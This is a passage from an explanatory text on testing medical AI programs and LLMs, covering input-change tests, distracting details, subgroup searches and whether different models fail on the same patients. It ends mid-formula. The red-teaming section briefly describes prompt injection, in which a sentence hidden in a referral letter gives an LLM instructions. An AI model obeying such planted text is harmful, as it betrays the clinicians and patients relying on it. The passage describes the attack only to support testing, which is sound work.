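Grouping patients can show that a program fails more often on those without a chest drain, but not that the missing drain is the reason, because those patients might also have smaller lung collapses. A tester can find out by digitally removing the drain from an X-ray and running the program again. If the score drops sharply and the editing left no other traces, the program was relying on the drain.

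The same approach works well for LLMs, because text is easy to edit. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried several changes on multiple-choice questions that came with medical images. These are some of the results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced by stronger ones:

| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, questions from *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
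| Image removed, questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, questions that clinicians thought needed it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Answer options reordered, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Image replaced by one that supports a different option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 did almost as well on the *JAMA* questions without the images, so its high score is very weak evidence that it can read them. Even on questions that supposedly required the image, it scored above the 20% expected from guessing when the image was withheld. It may have seen some of the questions in training or picked up clues from the answer options. The problem is common. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites research by Asadi and colleagues in which leading models kept 70 to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were missing.

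A program can reasonably use the text to guess an answer, as doctors form expectations from a patient's history, but the danger is that its answer will still follow the text when the image contradicts it. Replacing the image tests for this more directly, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by over 30 points when this was done. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and 40 questions is a small sample. Reordering the options did not lower GPT-5's accuracy when the image was included, so the results don't support the conclusion that any small change lowers its accuracy.

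Another change removes the answer that a model might recognize. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that the accuracy of some models fell from 80% to 42%. This suggests that they had been choosing the most familiar option, although a model might also avoid "None of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams.

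#### Irrelevant details

Real patients mention many things that have nothing to do with their illness. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues tested whether LLMs recognize such details. They used 750 script concordance questions, a format from medical education. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or decision, then adds a new piece of information. The test-taker judges whether the new information makes the diagnosis or decision more likely, less likely or neither. The score depends on how well the answer agrees with those of an expert panel.

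The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the best of ten LLMs, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The models matched or beat medical students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. About 30% of the questions added new information that should have changed nothing. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the models treated this information as significant about 90% of the time. Models trained to reason step by step were especially likely to give strong answers when a cautious one was right.

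An LLM loses points on this test whenever it disagrees with the panel, even if the panel is wrong. But panels of experts are unlikely to have been wrong about most of the red herrings, so the result suggests that the models of that time had a real weak spot on cases with a distracting detail. An average score on exam questions would not reveal this weak spot, because most facts in an exam question are relevant to the answer.

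Newer models may have improved. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models by giving them a chest X-ray along with up to five earlier reports about unrelated problems. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while general-purpose open models were more easily distracted. However, a whole report about a different part of the body may be easier to dismiss than a single detail that seems to fit the case, so a hospital should test with both.

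The order in which information arrives can matter too. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave LLMs the records of intensive care patients and an earlier estimate of each patient's risk. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence unchanged, raised the models' new estimates by an average of 26.2 percentage points. Some influence would be reasonable if the earlier estimate contained information missing from the current record. But the models' estimates also changed more when a patient's breathing got worse than when it improved by the same amount. Recovering patients would be a weak spot for an LLM with this tendency, and it might keep recommending intensive treatment longer than necessary.

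#### Making the comparison fair

A change test is informative only if the tester knows the right answer after the change. Even an added sentence about a patient's holiday can alter that answer, since a trip to the tropics makes malaria more likely. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), clinicians confirmed that the added details were irrelevant. The tester should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, because a program that always gives the same answer would pass every test that adds only irrelevant details.

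LLMs can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should run each original case several times before editing it. If the answer changes in 8% of these repeats, a change in 10% of the edited cases is very weak evidence that the edits had any effect.

### Hard cases and adversarial testing

Specialists can also write or select cases they expect a program to get wrong. For the collapsed-lung program, a radiologist might choose X-rays on which a fold of skin looks like the edge of a lung. A few dozen well-chosen cases can reveal more than thousands of routine ones. But specialists tend to choose cases that are difficult for people, so they may miss cases that any doctor would find easy but the program gets wrong. The program's score on such a set also can't be used to estimate its accuracy on ordinary patients.

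In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, clinicians try to make the program fail and use each answer to decide what to try next. Suppose an LLM correctly suggests a collapsed lung for a young man with sudden chest pain. The clinician might add that he has a history of panic attacks, or that a colleague has already diagnosed a pulled muscle. If the LLM then stops suggesting a collapsed lung, the clinician can change one detail at a time to find what caused the error. The tests can also cover misuse and technical attacks. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites research on prompt injection, in which text in the input, such as a sentence hidden in a referral letter, gives an LLM instructions that it should not follow.

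Adversarial testing can find weak spots that nobody had listed in advance, but it can't show how common they are. A clinician who finds ten failures may have found ten versions of the same problem, or a problem that would affect one patient in a million. To find out how often the program fails on that kind of case, the hospital has to collect new cases without selecting them for difficulty.

### The cost of a search and its limits

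Measuring a weak spot takes many patients. In the running example, the program found 44 of the 60 untreated collapsed lungs, so its sensitivity for these patients is 73%, give or take 11 percentage points. The earlier formula for a confidence interval can be rearranged to give the number of patients needed for a margin of *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

With *p* at 0.73 and *d* at 0.10, this comes to about 76 patients. Only 60 in every 10,000 X-rays show an untreated collapse, so the hospital would need roughly 12,700 X-rays to find 76 of them. For a margin of 5 points, it would need about 50,000.

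Showing that a weak spot exists takes far fewer patients than measuring it precisely. The program found 97% of the collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 73% in patients without one. Even with only 60 untreated patients, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

That reasoning holds if the hospital suspected drains from the start. If it searched through many groups and picked out the worst, chance becomes a much more likely explanation. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient had a drain or was lying down, make 180 groups when combined in pairs. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about nine of them would look unusual even if the program had no weak spots.

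The simplest remedy, which Bissoto and colleagues used, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.05/180, or about 0.0003. The gap between patients with and without drains would still easily count as significant, but a real weak spot in a group of ten patients might not. A strict threshold therefore reduces false discoveries but misses some real weak spots. A hospital that has time to wait should search with a looser threshold and then test the suspicious groups on new patients. The worst groups will usually look less bad the second time, because some of their poor results were bad luck.

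No search can rule out further weak spots. For example, a new type of implant may appear on X-rays next year. Even when an algorithm finds a group with many errors, the cause of the errors may remain unknown. Two of the groups that Bissoto and colleagues found contained many patients with tubes or other devices, but the classifier's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and the available records could not explain the difference.

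### Heat maps and a program's own explanations

Looking at how a program reaches its answers would take much less work than testing it on thousands of patients. Heat maps, like those Xu and colleagues showed to lay people, seem to make this possible. They helped DeGrave and colleagues, whose heat maps often highlighted the side markers and the edges of the X-rays. The researchers concluded that developers should use such methods before a program is used in clinics.

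But a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the program's answer, not what the program detected there. A chest drain often lies next to the collapsed lung it is treating, so a heat map could highlight the same area whether the program had detected the collapse or the drain. A shortcut such as the sharpness of the whole image has no location to highlight. A suspicious heat map is therefore a good reason to run a change test, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that the program has no shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) gives a similar warning about shortcuts that testers don't already suspect.

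When an LLM explains its answer in words, the explanation is more generated text and need not describe what produced the answer. Gu and colleagues found correct answers with explanations that described features the image did not contain. In some cases, the LLM had not received an image. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that the models in McCoy's study tended to justify red herrings instead of dismissing them. McCoy told The Gateway that one of his team's biggest concerns was that models will "explain a mistake in a way that makes you agree with them".

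A tester can check an LLM's explanation by changing the evidence it cites. Suppose the LLM diagnoses a collapsed lung and cites a thin line at the top of the left lung in the image. If it gives the same diagnosis after the tester removes the image, the diagnosis did not depend on that line.

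## Whether different diagnostic programs fail on the same patients

A hospital that finds a weak spot in one program might buy a second program to cover it. In the running example, the first program misses 16 of the 60 untreated collapsed lungs and the second misses 8. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both programs will miss only about two of the same patients. But if both tend to miss the same faint collapses, they could have all eight of the second program's misses in common.

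A shared weak spot is a kind of case on which several programs fail. Error correlation is how much more often two programs fail on the same cases than they would by chance. A tester can measure it only by running both on the same cases.

### Four expert systems on the same 105 patients

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four expert systems (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR) on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The programs' rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program beat the others on every measure.

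The best program failed on 29% of cases and the worst on 48%, but these rates don't show how often both failed on the same case. The worst program might have failed on every case that the best one did, or on none of them. If their failures were unrelated, both would have failed on about 14% of cases.

Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reanalysed the same cases and found one reason for the failures. Each of the four programs was significantly more likely to find the correct diagnosis if its knowledge base contained the disease. Separate teams had written the knowledge bases, so one program could lack a disease that another included. A hospital could find such gaps before using the programs on patients by comparing their lists of diseases.

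The programs and the experts also seem to have missed partly different diagnoses. On average, a program suggested fewer than half the diagnoses the experts had considered reasonable, but it also added about two per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

### LLMs on the same exam questions

LLMs have no list of diseases to compare, so researchers compare their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023) gave 16 LLMs the same 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. A later version of the study added models from 2024. The correlation between two models' results ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 among the seven strongest models, and from 0.14 to 0.46 for pairs of older models.

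GPT-4o missed 138 questions and Claude Opus missed 181. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 29 of the same questions, but their correlation of 0.58 implies about 104. Claude Opus therefore missed about three-quarters of the questions that GPT-4o missed, although it missed only 21% of all questions. The study calls its correlations "weak evidence" of shared strengths and weaknesses, which seems to understate the overlap for this pair. Although OpenAI and Anthropic developed the two models separately, the models' results were as closely related as those of Meta's Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1.

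How hard a question was for people explains little of why GPT-4o and Claude Opus tended to miss the same ones. About 8,000 medical students and graduates sat each round of the exam, and the LLMs' results had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.29 with the average human score on each question. A simple adjustment for human difficulty would lower the correlation between GPT-4o and Claude Opus from 0.58 to about 0.56.

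Part of the correlation could come from the exam's format. The researchers shuffled the answer options but gave every model the same order, so two models that tend to guess "A" would be right and wrong together more often. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models and found that the largest pattern, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. But this pattern came mostly from one very small model, so it probably explains little of the correlation between much stronger ones. A tester can remove most of the problem by asking each question with the options in several different orders.

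If two programs are wrong about the same patient but give different answers, the disagreement might alert a doctor. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They compared 71 LLMs on 14,042 questions from many subjects, each with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that as LLMs improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

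### Seven systems on 32 real cases

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, used 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with X-rays or other scans, rather than exam questions. In October 2026 they reported results for seven publicly available systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. An orthopaedic surgeon graded each answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

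The systems passed 47 of the 224 gradings, or 21%. The best passed eight cases and the worst five. Here is how much they failed together, next to what their pass rates alone would lead one to expect:

| | Observed | Expected if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two systems' verdicts | 74.4% | 66.8% |
| Cases that all seven failed | 11 | About 6 |
| Cases that all seven passed | 1 | Almost 0 |

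Systems that fail four cases in five will often fail together by chance, so the 11 cases out of 32 that every system failed are not strong evidence of a shared weakness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 74.4% agreement scores only 0.23, lower than for any pair of the strongest models on the Polish exam. The true figure may be higher, because each system answered each case once, and some gave a different answer to the same case on another day. This randomness makes even identical programs look less alike.

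On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option, and on 7 of them at least five did. If the systems had chosen at random among three wrong options, four or more would have agreed about half the time, so the 9 cases are not very surprising. But five or more would have agreed only about 14% of the time, or in one or two of the 11 cases instead of 7. Some of this agreement comes from the way Sharma and colleagues wrote the options, since several of the wrong ones were answers the systems had already given to the same cases without options.

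In some cases the systems made the same mistake. All seven missed a second fracture on a hip X-ray, and six of seven chose the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. In other cases they were wrong in different ways. A 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a nonexistent fracture next to the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. A doctor who consulted two of them might have noticed the contradiction and looked at the X-ray again.

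Sharma and colleagues accepted a case only if it contained something they expected to mislead a program, such as a hidden second injury or a history that contradicted the X-ray. The 79% failure rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary patients, and with only 32 cases, the level of agreement is also uncertain. They didn't test doctors on the same cases, so nobody knows how many of the 11 cases doctors would also have gotten wrong. Aditya Sharma works for the company FutrBridge, and the researchers may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept secret, which gives them a reason to emphasize failures. Several of the systems now have newer versions, some of which may handle these cases better.

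### Why the chance baseline changes the verdict

"Beyond chance" means more joint failures than a tester would expect from unrelated programs. The 66.8% in the table is calculated as if each program were equally likely to fail on every case. Real cases differ in difficulty, and any two programs will fail together more often on the difficult ones.

Suppose several hospitals test two programs on 2,000 patients with collapsed lungs. Each program misses 200 patients, mostly ones without a chest drain, and both miss the same 44.

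| | Collapsed lungs | Missed by each program | Expected joint misses if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 1,400 | 40 | 1 |
| Without a drain | 600 | 160 | 43 |
| Total, counting each group separately | 2,000 | 200 | 44 |
| Total, ignoring drains | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

A tester who ignores drains expects 20 joint misses, finds 44, and concludes that the programs share a weakness. Another tester, who allows for untreated collapses being harder, expects 44 and concludes that the programs are independent. Both calculate correctly, but the second tester has counted the shared weak spot as ordinary difficulty and so removed it from the result.

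The same thing happens with real LLMs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the results of 72 models on the kind of questions that Kim and colleagues used. The models agreed far more than expected under a baseline that accounted only for each model's accuracy. When the baseline also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

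This does not prove that the models were independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, question difficulty appeared to explain almost all of the agreement between them. The models' further similarity became visible only after the researchers added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had missed. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing a baseline according to how much agreement one wants to count as expected, and reporting whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable baseline.

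A poor baseline can also make programs look much too similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three LLMs estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that they behave like a single oracle with some noise. The error on each question was the stated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Any two models' errors are correlated partly because the same outcome is subtracted from both. If half the events happened, the errors of two programs that picked probabilities completely at random would have a correlation of 0.75. The LLMs may well share flaws, but 0.77 on this measure is weak evidence that they do.

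Whether to adjust the baseline for difficulty depends on the decision. A hospital does not need to adjust it to find out whether a second program would catch the first one's misses. In the example, the second program catches 156 of the 200 missed patients, or 78%, instead of the 90% that its sensitivity would suggest. The other 44 remain undiagnosed, whatever the reason both programs missed them. To find out why the programs fail together, the hospital needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the programs, such as the results of radiologists working without them.

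### Common components

Many developers start from an existing model instead of training a new one. For images, this is often a pretrained encoder, which has already learned from a large collection of pictures to turn an image into a list of numbers. The developer adds layers that turn those numbers into a medical result. Two products with different names can therefore contain the same encoder.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how much this matters. They took 11 public encoders and used them in programs that outline a structure on a medical image, such as a polyp. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a small final layer on top of it, four times over with different random starting values. Each program then got a score from 0 to 1 on every test image for how well its outline overlapped with an expert's. The table shows the average correlation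 between two programs' scores:

| Structure | Same encoder or closely related release | Different encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the bowel | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Left chamber of the heart | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Brain tumours | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Optic cup (the hollow where the nerve leaves the eye) | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc (the area around it) | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Programs with the same encoder did badly on nearly the same images. Image difficulty does not seem to explain the gap between the columns. Choi and colleagues estimated each image's difficulty from the average score of some encoder families and adjusted the other families' scores for it. The gap remained on every task. In a larger comparison of 17 encoders, different versions from the same family fell between the two levels, with average correlations of 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the task, compared with 0.19 to 0.65 for encoders from different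 families.

These programs were more alike than two commercial products would be, since those with the same encoder differed only in a very small final layer. When the researchers used a larger and more realistic set of final layers for the optic cup, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for programs with the same encoder but rose from 0.31 to 0.64 for those with different encoders. Programs with different encoders can therefore still share failures. The researchers estimated that four such programs were equivalent to only about 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task.

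The 11 encoders are not a representative sample of what hospitals can buy, and outlining a structure is a different task from diagnosing a disease. But a shared encoder could plausibly cause shared mistakes in diagnosis too, because if it loses a faint line on an X-ray, layers added after it cannot recover that line.

### Common training data and reference labels

Programs can also become alike because they learn from the same cases. Two developers who train on the same public X-rays may both end up with a classifier that relies on chest drains, even if the two classifiers share no components.

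Another experiment by Choi and colleagues is consistent with this. When they let training change the whole program instead of only the final layer, the correlation on the optic cup between programs with different encoders rose from 0.31 to between 0.58 and 0.66. The programs had started out different and then learned more from the same images. Another possible explanation is that better training removed each program's own mistakes and left mainly mistakes on images that are hard for any program.

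For LLMs, the causes are even harder to separate. Spiro lists three possible reasons for similar errors: the models learn from much of the same internet text, companies adjust them in similar ways using people's ratings of their answers, and their designs are similar. No experiment described here varied these factors one at a time.

Reference labels are the answers a program learns from, such as a radiologist's note that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. If the labels contain a systematic mistake, every program trained on them can learn it. Sometimes the labels come partly from another program. The developers of MRSegmentator, which outlines organs on scans, created some of its training labels with the help of TotalSegmentator, which does the same task. When Choi and colleagues compared them, the two programs' scores had a correlation of 0.98 on 60 CT scans and 0.92 on 60 MRI scans, almost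 as high as between two versions of MRSegmentator. The two programs also use the same software framework, so the labels may explain only part of the correlation.

Wrong test labels can also make programs seem to share a weak spot that does not exist, because every program that reads a mislabeled image correctly will appear to fail on it. The eye photographs in Choi's study came with outlines from six experts, so the researchers could repeat the comparison against each expert separately. Programs with the same encoder were still much more alike than the others.

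The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If radiologists often overlooked small collapses when they labelled the training X-rays, both programs would learn to call such X-rays normal, and a test that relied on radiologists' readings would not reveal the shared failure.

### Common retrieved sources

Some LLM products search medical sources before they answer, as CORA did for the physicians in Chanda's experiment. If different models look up the same material, it could fill their separate gaps or lead them to repeat the same error. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 LLMs and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, once from the question alone and once with a report that a separate search system had compiled from a curated radiology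 reference. All 34 models received the same report.

| | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models giving the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions that the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |

The report improved the average model but not the group. A vote among the 34 models beat every individual model without the report, but the best model beat the vote with it. These differences of a few questions could be due to chance, but there is good reason to expect them, because a vote corrects mistakes only when the models make different ones, and the report made the models more alike.

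The report increased agreement among the models on 95 questions where their most common answer was right and on 11 where it was wrong. In the worst case, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points, or about 27 of the 34 models. Drops this large were rare, and when the most common answer was wrong, typically only 59% of the models gave it.

Weak models gained the most accuracy from a common source. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, went from 86 correct answers to 121, while GPT-5 went from 142 to 147. A hospital choosing between two strong LLMs would therefore gain less than the averages suggest. Farajiamiri and colleagues did not report separately whether strong models were also less likely to follow a misleading report.

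### Telling the causes apart

Some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. An X-ray taken an hour too early may show no sign of a collapse, and then a second program cannot help, though a second X-ray might. The causes that lie in the programs call for different remedies, so it is worth finding out which one is at work. A tester can collect the cases on which two programs failed together and try these checks:

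| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Common component | Run a program with a different component on the same cases |
| Common training data | Change the suspected shortcut, for example by removing a chest drain from the image, and see whether both programs' scores drop |
| Common reference labels | Compare the labels with a better reference standard, such as a CT scan |
| Common retrieved sources | Run both programs again with the search switched off or with a different source |
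| Hard for anyone | Give the cases to doctors who have not seen the programs' answers |

None of these checks is conclusive alone. A program with a different component will usually have different training data too, so its success would not show whether the component or the data caused the other programs' failures. The check with doctors is the most useful to do first, because if most doctors get a case right, the programs share a weak spot that the hospital's own staff could cover.

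### What to ask about a product's origins

Two programs can share almost all of their weak spots or only a minority of them. Products with the same pretrained component will probably fail on many of the same patients. Leading LLMs from different companies are also likely to overlap a lot, judging by the Polish exam, though that evidence comes from older models and multiple-choice questions. For image programs with different components, the overlap depends heavily on the task. It was small for the optic disc and large for polyps, so a general figure would be of little use to a hospital.

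Before buying a second program as a check on the first, a hospital should put the same questions to both suppliers:

- Which pretrained model does the product contain, and which version?
- Which collections of images or records did the developer train it on?
- Who produced the reference labels, and did another program help?
- Which guidelines, textbooks or databases does it search before answering?
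- Will the supplier announce any change to these?

The last question matters because an update can give two products the same underlying LLM after the hospital has chosen them for being different.

Good answers are not enough, since two products may be related in ways that are not public. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total, too many for the matching answers to be a coincidence, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct connection between the models.

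The hospital should therefore also run the second program on the patients that the first one missed. If the first program missed 20 collapsed lungs and the second finds 90% of collapses overall, it should find about 18 of the 20 if their failures are unrelated. If it finds only 10, the share it would catch in the long run could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, because there are so few cases. But that whole range is below 90%, so the hospital has good evidence that the programs share a weak spot. It can then check what the 10 patients that both programs missed have in common.

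## What agreement between two opinions is worth

When two programs, or a doctor and a program, give the same answer, how much the match confirms that answer depends on how often both would be wrong about the same patient. Engineers worked out how to calculate this decades ago, for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors.

### Separately written programs still fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and using the majority's answer. The predicted benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently, so that if two versions each failed on one case in 1,000, both would fail on the same case only once in a million.

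Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar signals, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked without consulting each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

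Most of the programs were very good, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Students from both universities had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

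In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Their most common mistake was also geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

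Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Using a different agent made little difference, since the failures matched in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent.

A majority vote among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged only 173 failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 tests, and the groups that failed at all averaged 416, so nearly all of the failing groups must have failed on the same tests. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of them shared.

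### Why hard cases make failures coincide

Neither experiment involved diagnosis, but the explanation for the joint failures applies wherever some cases are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined all the programs that developers might write for a task. For each case, θ is the share of these programs that would fail, so it is high for a hard case. If developers produce two programs separately, the chance that both fail on that case is θ².

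The chance that both fail on a case picked at random is therefore the average of θ² over all cases. Let *m* be the average of θ, which is simply the average failure rate. The variance of θ measures how unequal the cases are in difficulty:

variance = average of (θ − *m*)² = average of θ² − *m*².

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

chance that both fail = *m*² + variance of θ.

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *m*² alone. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, so we should expect separately developed programs to fail together more often than independence implies. Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if one program has failed, the case was probably difficult, which makes another program more likely to fail too.

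In the running example, the program misses 10% of 200 collapsed lungs, but 2.9% of those with a chest drain and 26.7% of those without. Suppose a second program has the same miss rates. Independence predicts that both will miss 1% of the patients, or 2 of the 200. Since 70% of the patients have a drain and 30% do not, the variance is

0.7 × (0.029 − 0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.267 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.012.

Adding this to 0.01 gives 0.022, or about 4.4 patients in 200, nearly all of them without a drain. The earlier example had the same rate, with 44 joint misses among 2,000 patients.

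Even 4.4 may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that a missing drain is the only thing that makes a collapse harder to find. If small collapses are also harder to find, the variance is larger. In the extreme case, both programs miss the same 20 patients, and the second finds no collapse that the first missed.

The assumption that programs fail independently can be most misleading when the programs are very accurate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which programs fail on 0.58% of cases on average. If the failures were independent, two of these programs would both fail on about one case in 30,000. But nearly all the failures occur on two rare kinds of input, so both programs fail on about one case in 270.

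Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average pair of programs. A particular pair can do much better or worse, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, so a hospital has to test the two programs it plans to use.

### Choosing a second program that fails elsewhere

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs that developers deliberately build in different ways. Different cases may then be hard for each program. If programs A and B have average failure rates *m*A and *m*B, then

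chance that both fail = *m*A × *m*B + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both programs. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and both programs then err on the same case less often than they would if their errors were independent.

The next table combines the original collapsed-lung program with three possible second programs. It assumes that, apart from the drain, nothing links their misses.

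| Second program | Missed with a drain (of 140) | Missed without a drain (of 60) | Missed in total | Missed by both programs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spot | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| The less accurate rival described earlier | 17 | 8 | 25 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Opposite weak spot | 18 | 2 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The rival is a better second reader than a program with the same weak spot as the first, even though it misses five more patients. A program with the opposite weak spot would be better still. A developer might produce one by training a program only on untreated patients, so that it makes mistakes on patients with drains.

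A second program that fails on different cases from the first may be hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that difficulty was positively correlated in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and that a negative correlation appeared only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They also warn that a second program can fail on different cases and still be so inaccurate that the pair does worse.

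Knowing that two LLMs come from different suppliers does little to predict whether they will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor using 38 LLMs. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns the texts share. Models whose answers shared fewer patterns were also less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, measured on a scale where 0 is chance, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was modest and the benchmarks were mostly not medical, so the method could help a hospital choose which pairs to test but could not replace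 the test.

### What a matching result adds

In the first worked example, 200 of 10,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and one program's flags were right 27% of the time. If a second program with the same weak spot flags the same X-ray, a collapsed lung becomes more likely, but how much more likely depends on the programs' false alarms.

About 164 of the 200 patients with collapsed lungs receive flags from both programs. Each program also flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy patients. If these false alarms are unrelated, about 25 healthy patients receive two flags, and 87% of double flags are right. But suppose both programs tend to mistake a skin fold for the edge of a lung, and 40% of their false alarms fall on the same patients. Then 196 healthy patients receive two flags, and only 46% of double flags are right.

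A hospital could instead act when either program flags an X-ray. It would find about 16 more collapsed lungs than with one program, but it would also get about 466 more false alarms if the two programs' false alarms are unrelated, or 294 more if the programs share 40% of them. Shared false alarms therefore make agreement less informative, but they also mean that a second program adds fewer new ones. A test of two programs should count shared errors separately for sick and healthy patients.

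If both programs find no collapse on an X-ray, the chance of a missed collapse falls from about one in 467 to one in 2,000. But nearly all of the remaining misses are in patients without a drain, so the agreement is much less reassuring for them than the average suggests.

### How many opinions a group is worth

For larger groups, researchers often convert the correlation between failures into an "effective size". For *M* programs, it is

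*M* / [1 + (*M* − 1)*r*],

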